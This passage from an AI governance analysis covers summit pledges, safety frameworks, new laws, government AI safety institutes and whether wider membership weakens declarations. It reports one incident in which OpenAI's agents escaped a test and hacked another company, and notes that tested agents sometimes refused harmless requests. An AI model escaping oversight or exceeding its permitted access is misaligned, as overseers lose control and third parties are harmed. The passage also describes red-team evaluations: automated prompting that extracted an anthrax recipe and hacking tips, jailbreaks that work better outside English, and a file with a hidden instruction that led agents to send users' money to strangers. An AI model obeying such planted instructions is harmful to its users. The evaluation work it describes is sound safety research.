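Companies did best on promises that suited their business, such as reporting what their models can do, which every developer wants customers to know. The promise most directly useful to officials was to share non-public information with the government, and only two companies could show that they did. They could show it because they had agreed to let the American AI safety institute examine their models.

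A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The average of 53% could therefore understate what companies did. But some of the scoring was generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

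Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on how the White House designed the pledges, with vague wording and no way to monitor the results. They recommend precise promises, aimed at the companies able to carry them out, with public evidence that others can verify. The Seoul commitments were easier to verify in one respect, because outsiders can see whether a company published its framework by the deadline. But the commitments put nobody in charge of checking whether companies followed those frameworks.

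### Did the Seoul summit cause the frameworks?

At least three of the twelve frameworks were not a result of the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had theirs before the summit, which asked other companies to do what these three were already doing. In the British government's announcement, an OpenAI vice-president described the commitments as promoting practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year".

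The Seoul pledge probably had more influence on the other companies. The other nine policies that METR found appeared between August 2024 and March 2025, around the Paris deadline, and none followed in the next nine months. If companies had only been copying the leaders at their own pace, the policies would more likely have been spread over a longer period. Samsung and IBM also responded to Seoul, although their documents did not meet the standard.

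As another rough comparison, five of the seven companies in the index that signed at Seoul had published a framework, while neither of the two that didn't sign had. But companies that already intended to write one would have found it easier to sign. Similarly, the first seven companies to sign the White House pledges averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues thought this was probably because the first group's existing practices matched the pledges better.

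European law may also have motivated companies, since the European Parliament had passed the AI Act before the Seoul summit and they could see legal duties coming. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks that five developers have published since to approaching deadlines in the EU and the United States. Most plausibly, the summit persuaded several companies to publish their first frameworks by early 2025, and legislation then gave them a stronger reason to improve them. There is much less evidence that the summit made any of them hold back a model.

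### Which pledges are now law

Several governments have since made parts of the Seoul commitments compulsory.

| Rule | In effect | What developers must do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | August 2025 | Manage severe risks from the most capable models; under the code, write a safety framework and report serious incidents | The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way |
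| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Fines of up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and carry out a similar framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |

California now legally requires large frontier developers to do what eight signatories promised but failed to do. A December 2025 executive order challenged state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues say Congress would generally have to act to override them.

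The EU's approach may help explain Mistral's position. Mistral signed the code of practice, which requires a safety framework, but the EU process is less public than the Hiroshima reports. Mistral could therefore have given regulators a framework that outsiders have not seen. That would satisfy the EU but not the Seoul commitments, which called for publication.

The laws are weaker on the promise to stop. California requires a company to follow its framework, but the company still writes its own thresholds. If it has removed its pledge to pause, the law doesn't require it to pause. A $1 million fine is also small compared with the income a frontier developer could lose by delaying a release.

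China has no equivalent duty. Its August 2023 rules require developers to register many public systems and pass a security assessment before release, but these checks mainly concern content, discrimination and individual rights. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require frameworks for catastrophic risk as well. That requirement would cover the three Chinese companies that did not keep their Seoul promise.

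The frameworks also informed the rules in the EU, California and New York, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some supporters of the Seoul commitments had hoped for this, including Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, who said at the time that they would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Lawmakers could see from the companies' own documents that thresholds and tests were practical, and a developer would struggle to call a duty impossible after promising to do the same thing. For governments, this influence may matter more than how well each company kept its pledges.

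### More pledges in late 2026

Governments still ask for voluntary promises. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement includes internal controls and independent audits. The audits could supply the outside check that the 2023 promises lacked, if the auditors publish enough for others to judge the results. The administration is considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

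The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. They began with a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the ten principles. LaCasse lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Call in November, so they made three sets of safety promises in about ten weeks. Anyone tracking whether they keep their promises now has to check these three sets as well as their Seoul commitments.

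## What continues between summits

Some supporters of the AI summits judge them by the institutions they started, because a government can forget a pledge more easily than it can close an office with a hundred staff. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo from a research group at the Oxford Martin School, count national AI safety institutes and an international scientific report among the summits' early achievements. The institutes, the network that links them and the report all outlasted the meetings where governments announced them, though some may not have needed a summit to exist.

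### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) examined the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three were technical bodies whose mandate covered only the safety of advanced AI, and none could regulate companies. Their main work was evaluation, which means giving a model tasks to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. They also did research, helped develop standards and worked with companies and other governments.

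The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one such test. Four experts at the British institute asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute gives its results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

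The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, cannot order a company to fix anything or delay a release, and it relies on companies for access. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The Star reports that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, but the institute says on its website that it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies explain their methods in general terms but withhold the details.

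### Which governments founded one

Other governments followed in the six months after the British and American announcements around Bletchley. The table combines figures from Araujo and colleagues, the British institute and CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

| Government | Origin of the institute | Published money and staff |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Taskforce from April 2023; institute from November 2023 | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2026 |
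| United States | Announced in November 2023 | $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024 |
| European Union | AI Office, early 2024 | €46.5 million to set up the whole office; about 50 staff expected in its safety unit |
| Japan | February 2024 | Funding unclear in 2024 |
| Canada | Funding announced in April 2024 | C$50 million over an unstated period |
| Singapore | Existing research centre, given the role in May 2024 | $37 million to set up the centre in 2022 |
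| South Korea | Announced at the Seoul summit, May 2024 | No total; $1.8 million a year for research on AI-generated content |
| France | Evaluation programme of two research bodies, May 2024 | Funding unclear in 2024 |

By late 2024, Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would set up institutes. Kenya now has one, and Australia opened an AI security centre in 2026.

These bodies differ widely in size. The American institute was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star, so the British one had nearly nine times as much. A meeting of "AI safety institutes" can include one that tests unreleased frontier models and another with a handful of staff and no computers of its own.

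### The international network

The network grew out of the leaders' statement on cooperation in Seoul. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the same ten were members in 2026. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy had signed it but did not become founding members. China and India are not members, although The Star lists both among the countries with similar institutes.

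The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Members agreed to work on research, testing methods, common ways of interpreting tests, and including more countries. They also said risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. The largest amount for the first year, $3.8 million, was due to come from USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration shut down in 2025.

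Members met again in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego that December. In San Diego they dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator for 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which members agreed, including that an evaluation should have a clear objective and that others should be able to repeat it. Members had not settled how much to publish when a test reveals a dangerous capability, or how to test a complete AI system and not just the model inside it.

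The network completed its first guidance document in 2026, when members met in Seoul. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice for outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs. The work is useful but slow, as members took more than a year and a half to produce this first document, and guidance on AI agents was still to come.

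### The three joint tests

Between November 2024 and July 2025 the network published three joint tests.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore on fraud and data leaks; United Kingdom on cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two anonymous models as agents in each part |
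| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 14 languages | Requests involving five kinds of harm, in ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking exercises |
| Main finding | Small differences in method change the score | Safeguards are slightly weaker outside English | Agents often fail, and AI judges often misjudge them |
| Main limit | Old tests that models had largely mastered | Mostly single runs; few human reviewers | Few tasks; single runs in the fraud and leak tests |

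In the pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same maths problems and got scores more than five percentage points apart. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the institutes compared their code and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final answer. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

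If several countries banned any model that scored above 90% on a test of dangerous knowledge, errors like these, caused by a software setting, could make the same model legal in Singapore and illegal in the United States. Governments that want shared thresholds need to solve this problem first, which they can do only by comparing their work.

For the language test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Another AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers checked its grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety results in other languages were generally within 10 to 15% of those in English. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied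 part of the harmful instructions.

The test of agents covered systems that can use tools, such as email or a bank account, to carry out a task. In some cases, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that one model passed about 46% of the fraud and leak tasks and the other about 23%. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly, so the pass rate reflects incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour. Each model attempted only 156 tasks in each language.

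The AI judges were also unreliable. On average, one judge's verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in 23% of cases and the other's in 28%, and the judges were usually more lenient. In one case they did not flag a request to move money out of stolen accounts as malicious. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

In the cybersecurity part of the joint testing exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU varied the test settings to see which ones affected the results. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. It also reports that faults in the test computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that agents failed, so the scores may understate what the agents could do.

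In all three exercises, the institutes were mainly testing evaluation methods. They did not set out to decide whether a particular model was safe to release, which was the purpose of the testing governments discussed at Bletchley. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no joint exercise published after July 2025. Individual institutes have continued to test new models, but the network has published no shared results on the much more capable agents released since.

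Adan and colleagues also report that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the test of agents, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own methods. Adan and colleagues argue that a country in Kenya's position contributes to an evaluation without being able to conduct one independently. They recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and having each lead at least one part of the exercise.

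The existing division of labour is defensible. Before the network first met, CSIS recommended that the most developed institutes take on more and that newer ones, such as Kenya's, contribute in specialised ways. This avoids wasting money on ten sets of equipment. Canada is rich and also has no record of running models in these exercises, so poverty alone may not explain Kenya's role. But writing tasks for Singapore to run will not be enough if the aim is for Kenya to check a model that its own banks want to use.

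### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio's report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, is loosely modelled on the assessments that inform climate talks. An interim edition came out before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the latest edition, reviews evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it creates and how to manage them. More than 100 experts contributed. According to the report, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The UN's climate panel gives governments more control, since they approve its main summaries line by line. The AI report's process is quicker and makes it harder for a government to weaken a finding, but no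 government has to accept the result.

It is hard to point to a law or budget that a government changed because of the report. The Paris summit opened less than two weeks after the first full edition appeared, but the organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* Governments do seem to like the format, since the UN later created its own scientific panel with Bengio as co-chair. Officials may also use the report in private briefings, which would leave little public trace.

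### New governments and new names

The British institute has worked under three prime ministers. Keir Starmer's government kept it after defeating Rishi Sunak's in July 2024. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute to reflect a focus on crime and national security, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). In September 2026, Andy Burnham's government made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

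The institute's work changed less than its new name might suggest. It still studies loss of control, cyber attacks and whether AI systems behave as their developers intend. These were central concerns at Bletchley.

The American institute changed more sharply. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the institute took no part in the network's test of agents, published the following month. President Biden had asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million for the institute and related research and standards work, but The Star's figure for 2026 suggests little of that money reached the institute. The centre still stayed in the network and hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025. NIST (2026) said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions.

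Both institutes probably survived because they were useful at home. Ministers wanted to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid, whatever they thought of global governance. Companies also had reasons to support a government body that tested their models but could not fine them. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those urging Congress to establish the American institute in law.

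That support could weaken if an institute became a regulator. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow louder. With legal powers, the institute could demand access that companies now grant voluntarily. But developers might then share only what the law required, and the institute would lose the informal cooperation that much of its knowledge depends on.

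### Which would exist without the summits?

Britain would almost certainly have an institute even without the summits, because in April 2023 its government announced the taskforce that became the institute, two months before it announced the first summit. The EU would also have its AI Office, because the office enforces the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. Singapore's research centre dates from 2022, but it took on its safety role in the month of the Seoul summit.

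The summits more likely influenced the smaller or later institutes. Araujo and colleagues think the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced the American and Japanese ones. South Korea announced its own institute at the Seoul summit. Australia's centre came about differently. The British institute was by then promoting the idea itself, and Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders. The centre opened the next year.

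Some cooperation between institutes would also have happened without the summits. The United States and Britain signed an agreement on testing in April 2024, before the Seoul summit, and Britain had separate partnerships with Canada and France. These agreements would probably not have led to a ten-member network that included Kenya. The scientific report has the strongest connection to the summits, because governments commissioned it at Bletchley and no existing body was preparing a similar one.

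The summits therefore did more to connect the institutes and spread the model than to create the largest institutes, so the claim that institutions are the summits' main effect is only partly right.

### The Oxford proposals

The summits themselves have changed much less than the bodies around them. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an update to the 2025 memo, argue that the series still depends on informal rules, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. They think this limits its long-term effect on policy. They renew four proposals, which the original memo explains in more detail:

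- **Two tracks of participation.** Countries with advanced AI industries, relevant expertise or rules for the technology would discuss the governance of the most capable systems, along with leading companies. A much wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public.
- **A durable secretariat.** A small core team would stay in place from one summit to the next, and each host would add its own staff.
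- **Coordinated agendas.** The previous, current and next hosts would work together on a plan covering several years.
- **Technical meetings between summits.** Officials and experts would check progress on earlier promises and prepare decisions for leaders.

The Seoul promise to work on risk thresholds shows what these changes might achieve. Under the proposed system, South Korea would have helped France and India plan the Paris summit. A permanent team would have tracked the promise, and a technical meeting could have reviewed a draft in the autumn. Ministers would at least have had to explain why they were dropping the idea.

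However, the memo would leave each host the final say over its summit's results, so France could still have ignored the draft. A secretariat cannot make governments want an agreement, and the technical problems with thresholds would have remained.

Who joins the advanced track would be the most contentious question. The memo suggests judging countries partly by their AI capabilities, which would bring in China but leave most governments in the other track. It would also give leading AI companies membership, or at least observer status. Two of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit, although the memo states that authors did not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

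Governments have already moved slightly towards the proposals. The memo proposed choosing hosts two years ahead, and by mid-2026 the series had hosts through 2028. The Emirates are also expected to have a part in the Geneva summit, which would give them a role in two consecutive meetings.

### The case against a permanent bureaucracy

The Oxford group itself wants to avoid "a full-blown bureaucracy", and in its 2025 memo it counts the ability to meet regularly without a formal structure among the summits' strengths. Britain organised the Bletchley summit in a few months. If there had been a permanent council and budget, members would first have had to agree on who paid, who voted and whether to invite China.

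Hosts also need a reason to take on the expense, such as the chance to choose the priorities, as Switzerland has done for Geneva. A government that only provided the venue for someone else's agenda might prefer to spend the money on something else. The United States would be another obstacle because it objects to international bodies with authority over AI and might see even a small secretariat as the beginning of one.

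Another permanent body would also compete for officials who understand AI. CSIS warned in 2024 that this group was small and that AI forums were already making demands on it. In the summer of 2026 these officials had meetings in Évian, Geneva and Shanghai within about five weeks. The OECD already has staff who compare national policies, and the UN has a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, so a large summit secretariat would duplicate some of their work.

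These objections are much weaker against a team of five or six people whose main job is to keep a public record of promises. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit, plans to track commitments from past and future summits, which would cost governments nothing. But an outside group cannot make a ministry report what it has done. A small official team would be more likely to get answers if governments agreed in advance to report to it. In the network of institutes, one member acts as coordinator, which is a cheap arrangement. Switzerland could take that role for the summits by publishing a list of unfinished promises before June 2027 and passing it on to the Emirates.

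## Does wider membership weaken what is agreed?

The Oxford group's plan for two tracks assumes that smaller groups can agree on more. Velasco and colleagues think a summit open to every country would be more complex, lose focus and struggle to reach agreement. Their advanced track might include only the EU and 15 countries, among them the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates.

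Supporters of universal forums reply that narrow deals fail because everyone outside them can carry on as before. A customer can buy from a company whose government never signed, and governments that had no say in a rule have little reason to follow it.

### Breadth and depth

Researchers on international cooperation describe a trade-off between an agreement's breadth, which is the number of states that join, and its depth, which is how much each must do beyond what it would have done anyway. If all members must accept the same duty and any of them can refuse, the duty cannot exceed what the least willing member will accept. Adding a member can lower that limit but cannot raise it.

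In an invented example, four countries are negotiating a minimum period of safety testing before a company may release a frontier model. Country A would accept up to 12 weeks, B 10, C 8 and D 2. Their companies release 40 such models a year: 4 in A, 4 in B, 12 in C and 20 in D.

| Who joins | Common minimum | Models covered, out of 40 | Total weeks of required testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 weeks | 4 | 48 |
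| A and B | 10 weeks | 8 | 80 |
| A, B and C | 8 weeks | 20 | 160 |
| All four | 2 weeks | 40 | 80 |

Admitting C is worthwhile because it brings in many more models and gives up only two weeks of testing. Admitting D halves the total. But without D, half the models would not have to be tested at all, and one of those could cause a disaster. Which deal is better depends on how quickly tests find the worst faults. All four countries should join if two weeks is usually enough, but if it takes a month, the deal among three is safer for the models it covers.

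D can also undermine an agreement by staying out of it. D's companies can take customers from C's companies while C's wait eight weeks, so C may refuse to join unless D does. That would leave an agreement between only A and B, with the same 80 weeks as the universal deal but only a fifth of the models. This is the best argument for universal membership, and it applies wherever a rule puts the companies that follow it at a disadvantage.

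The trade-off largely disappears if countries can accept different duties. If each of the four required the longest period it would tolerate, the total would be 224 weeks, more than under any common rule. However, C might not agree, because it would hold its companies back for longer than D would.

The trade-off is much weaker for shared definitions and reporting formats, since no country gains much by staying out.

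### Starting shallow or starting small

Governments can also begin with an easy agreement and make it more demanding as more countries join. The ozone treaties are the best-known example. In 1985 governments agreed on little more than research and cooperation. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals, and in 1990 they decided to phase them out. They also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

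By this reasoning, a general AI declaration is worth having because it brings governments back for further talks. The AI summits worked this way at first. At Bletchley Park, governments agreed that frontier models could be dangerous, and six months later in Seoul, most of them planned to define what level of danger was unacceptable. The next two hosts moved on to other subjects. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of the Montreal Protocol's success to its clearly defined scope. The AI summits have not kept one, which makes it hard to deepen an agreement from one meeting to the next.

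The opposite approach is for a small group to agree on a demanding text and let others join afterwards. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration a year late, and the published list of governments backing the Paris Call grew from six to nine within a day. These additions did not weaken either text, because both were already final. However, latecomers have no say in the text, and supporters of universal membership object to this.

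### Five declarations compared

The table compares the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement, the Paris statement of 2025, the New Delhi declaration and the Paris Call. The Paris statement entry follows the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The New Delhi wording comes from the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), and the number of endorsers comes from IANS. The Paris Call entry uses Government.nl's list of 10 November.

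| Text | Endorsers | US and China | Severe risks named | Specific actions | Deadlines and follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both | Cyber attacks, biotechnology, loss of control | Support a research network; develop national policies based on risk | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | US only | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade oversight | Define risk thresholds; share test data "as appropriate" | Proposals on thresholds before the French summit |
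| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | China only | None | A platform for public-interest AI; observatories on energy and jobs | No deadlines; four later events listed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Both | None | "Take note" of voluntary initiatives | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 governments, plus companies | Neither | Cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control | Publish test results; build shutdown mechanisms; protect whistleblowers | None |

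Nobody appears to have published a systematic text analysis of all five declarations, but a simple word count gives a rough idea of what one might find. "Risk" or "risks" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, 22 times in the Seoul statement, once in the Paris statement, never in the New Delhi declaration and 13 times in the Paris Call. "Safety" is also missing from the New Delhi text, while "voluntary" appears there ten times. The New Delhi declaration and the Paris Call are about equally long, so length explains little of the difference between them.

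At Seoul, ministers wrote that they were "committed" to supporting innovation, AI education and access to AI resources, but on safety they used weaker verbs, such as "recognize", "encourage" and "plan". In the Paris Call, the signatories "commit" directly to safety measures.

### Where the trade-off fits

At first sight, wider membership seems to weaken what is agreed, as supporters of small groups would expect. The three texts endorsed by fewer than 30 governments name severe risks, while the two endorsed by about 60 or more do not. The smallest group made the firmest promises on safety, and the largest mostly took note of things rather than committing to them.

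However, governments decide whether to sign after they have seen the wording. Nine governments may have agreed on a demanding text because there were only nine of them, or the demanding text may have deterred the others. A demanding text would have few signatories in either case, but inviting fewer countries would produce a stronger agreement only in the first.

Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement does not fit either explanation. The British government said the statement was too vague. If that was its real reason, it refused because the statement required too little of signatories.

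### Where it does not fit

Membership hardly changed between Bletchley and Seoul, yet the Seoul text is much more specific. The main difference was that China did not sign at Seoul, so which countries took part may have mattered more than how many. But China's absence cannot fully explain firmer texts, because China had accepted the phrase "catastrophic harm" at Bletchley.

The Paris Call is also a poor example of the small group that the Oxford memo has in mind. All 16 of the memo's possible core members endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, 15 endorsed the Seoul statement and 14 the Paris statement. Only five of them signed the Paris Call: Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It is an agreement among willing governments, most of which host no leading developer. Although there were so few signatories, they set no deadline, whereas 27 countries and the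 EU had set one in Seoul.

Comparing Bletchley with New Delhi raises the most doubt about the trade-off. The same 16 powers endorsed both texts, and about 60 more countries endorsed the second. But Fiji, Botswana and Bolivia had little apparent reason to block a sentence about biological weapons, since they have no frontier developers to protect and could suffer as much as anyone from an attack. Kazakhstan and Kenya endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and seven months later their leaders signed the Call for Control, which is far more explicit about the dangers than the declaration.

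The least willing participant was probably one of the large powers. By 2026 the United States had a government that dismissed talk of existential risk as ideology, and India wanted a text about access and growth. Both would belong to any core group. If American objections kept severe risks out of the New Delhi text, inviting 15 countries instead of 89 would not have changed that.

Events also affected what governments agreed. France hosted both the broad Paris summit and the meeting that produced the Paris Call, 21 months apart under the same president. Between the two meetings, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked another company. That incident gave governments a reason to write about loss of control, whatever the size of the group.

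### Comparisons within a single meeting

Some of these difficulties disappear when one host produces two texts at about the same time, because the state of AI and the politics are nearly the same for both.

At Bletchley, the full group agreed on a description of the risks, while ten of the countries and the EU went on to discuss testing models and sharing the results. This fits a trade-off between wide membership and strong agreements, although Britain chose the smaller group for its "shared values" as well as its size.

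At Seoul, the ministers' text had the larger membership and the more precise promise, which was to work on thresholds by a known date. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), agreed by a smaller group of leaders, affirmed more generally that countries should work together on the science of AI safety. Yet the network of institutes that grew out of the leaders' statement met six months later and still exists, while the ministers' thresholds never appeared. The leaders also had the easier task, since several of their countries already had institutes and nobody knew how to measure the thresholds.

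The Paris statement had many signatories, but the footnotes in Digital Watch's copy name only nine founding members of the platform for public-interest AI: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The other signatories could welcome the project without contributing to it. A broad agreement therefore need not stop a smaller group, not limited to rich countries, from doing more.

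The subject of an agreement also affects how many governments will sign. In the same week as the Paris Call, dozens of countries signed a separate French declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The United Arab Emirates signed it but was not among the nine governments behind the Paris Call. Protecting children is popular with voters nearly everywhere, and most governments find it less contentious than supervising the most advanced models.

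### What the Geneva summit could show

Five texts are too few to separate the effect of membership from everything else that changed, and counting the words in a sixth will not help much. In June 2027, the Swiss hosts could learn more by asking different kinds of governments to consider the same specific duty.

For example, the hosts could draft an annex in which governments promise to warn one another when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to systems abroad. Before the negotiations, each government would say privately whether it could accept a time limit of 24 hours, 72 hours or a week, or no limit at all. If 70 would accept a week but only 12 would accept 24 hours, the hosts would have measured the trade-off between wide membership and a strict limit for that duty. They would also know which governments were preventing a shorter limit, and whether those countries had frontier developers.

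The hosts could then open the strictest version to any government that wanted it and the weakest to everyone. A year later, researchers could check which governments had sent warnings. They would also need to know what each government was doing before it signed. Supporters of small groups would expect the strict signatories to do clearly more than the rest. Supporters of universal membership would expect the strict version to achieve little if the countries where most incidents began had stayed out.

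Switzerland has some experience of speaking for a medium-sized group. La Télé reported that Albert Rösti spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 on behalf of about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year. The summit's hosts could show a draft to those governments first and then to all participants, and publish both versions. Independent readers, not told which version was which, could score them for named risks, specific actions and deadlines.

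Even without such an experiment, the main Geneva text will provide some evidence. If 80 or more governments, including the United States and China, name loss of control and promise something specific about it, wide membership cannot have kept severe risks out of the New Delhi declaration. If they leave it out, the result will be harder to interpret, because the United States might also have objected in a group of 16. Dated drafts would show whether the wording disappeared before or after the smaller countries joined the discussion.
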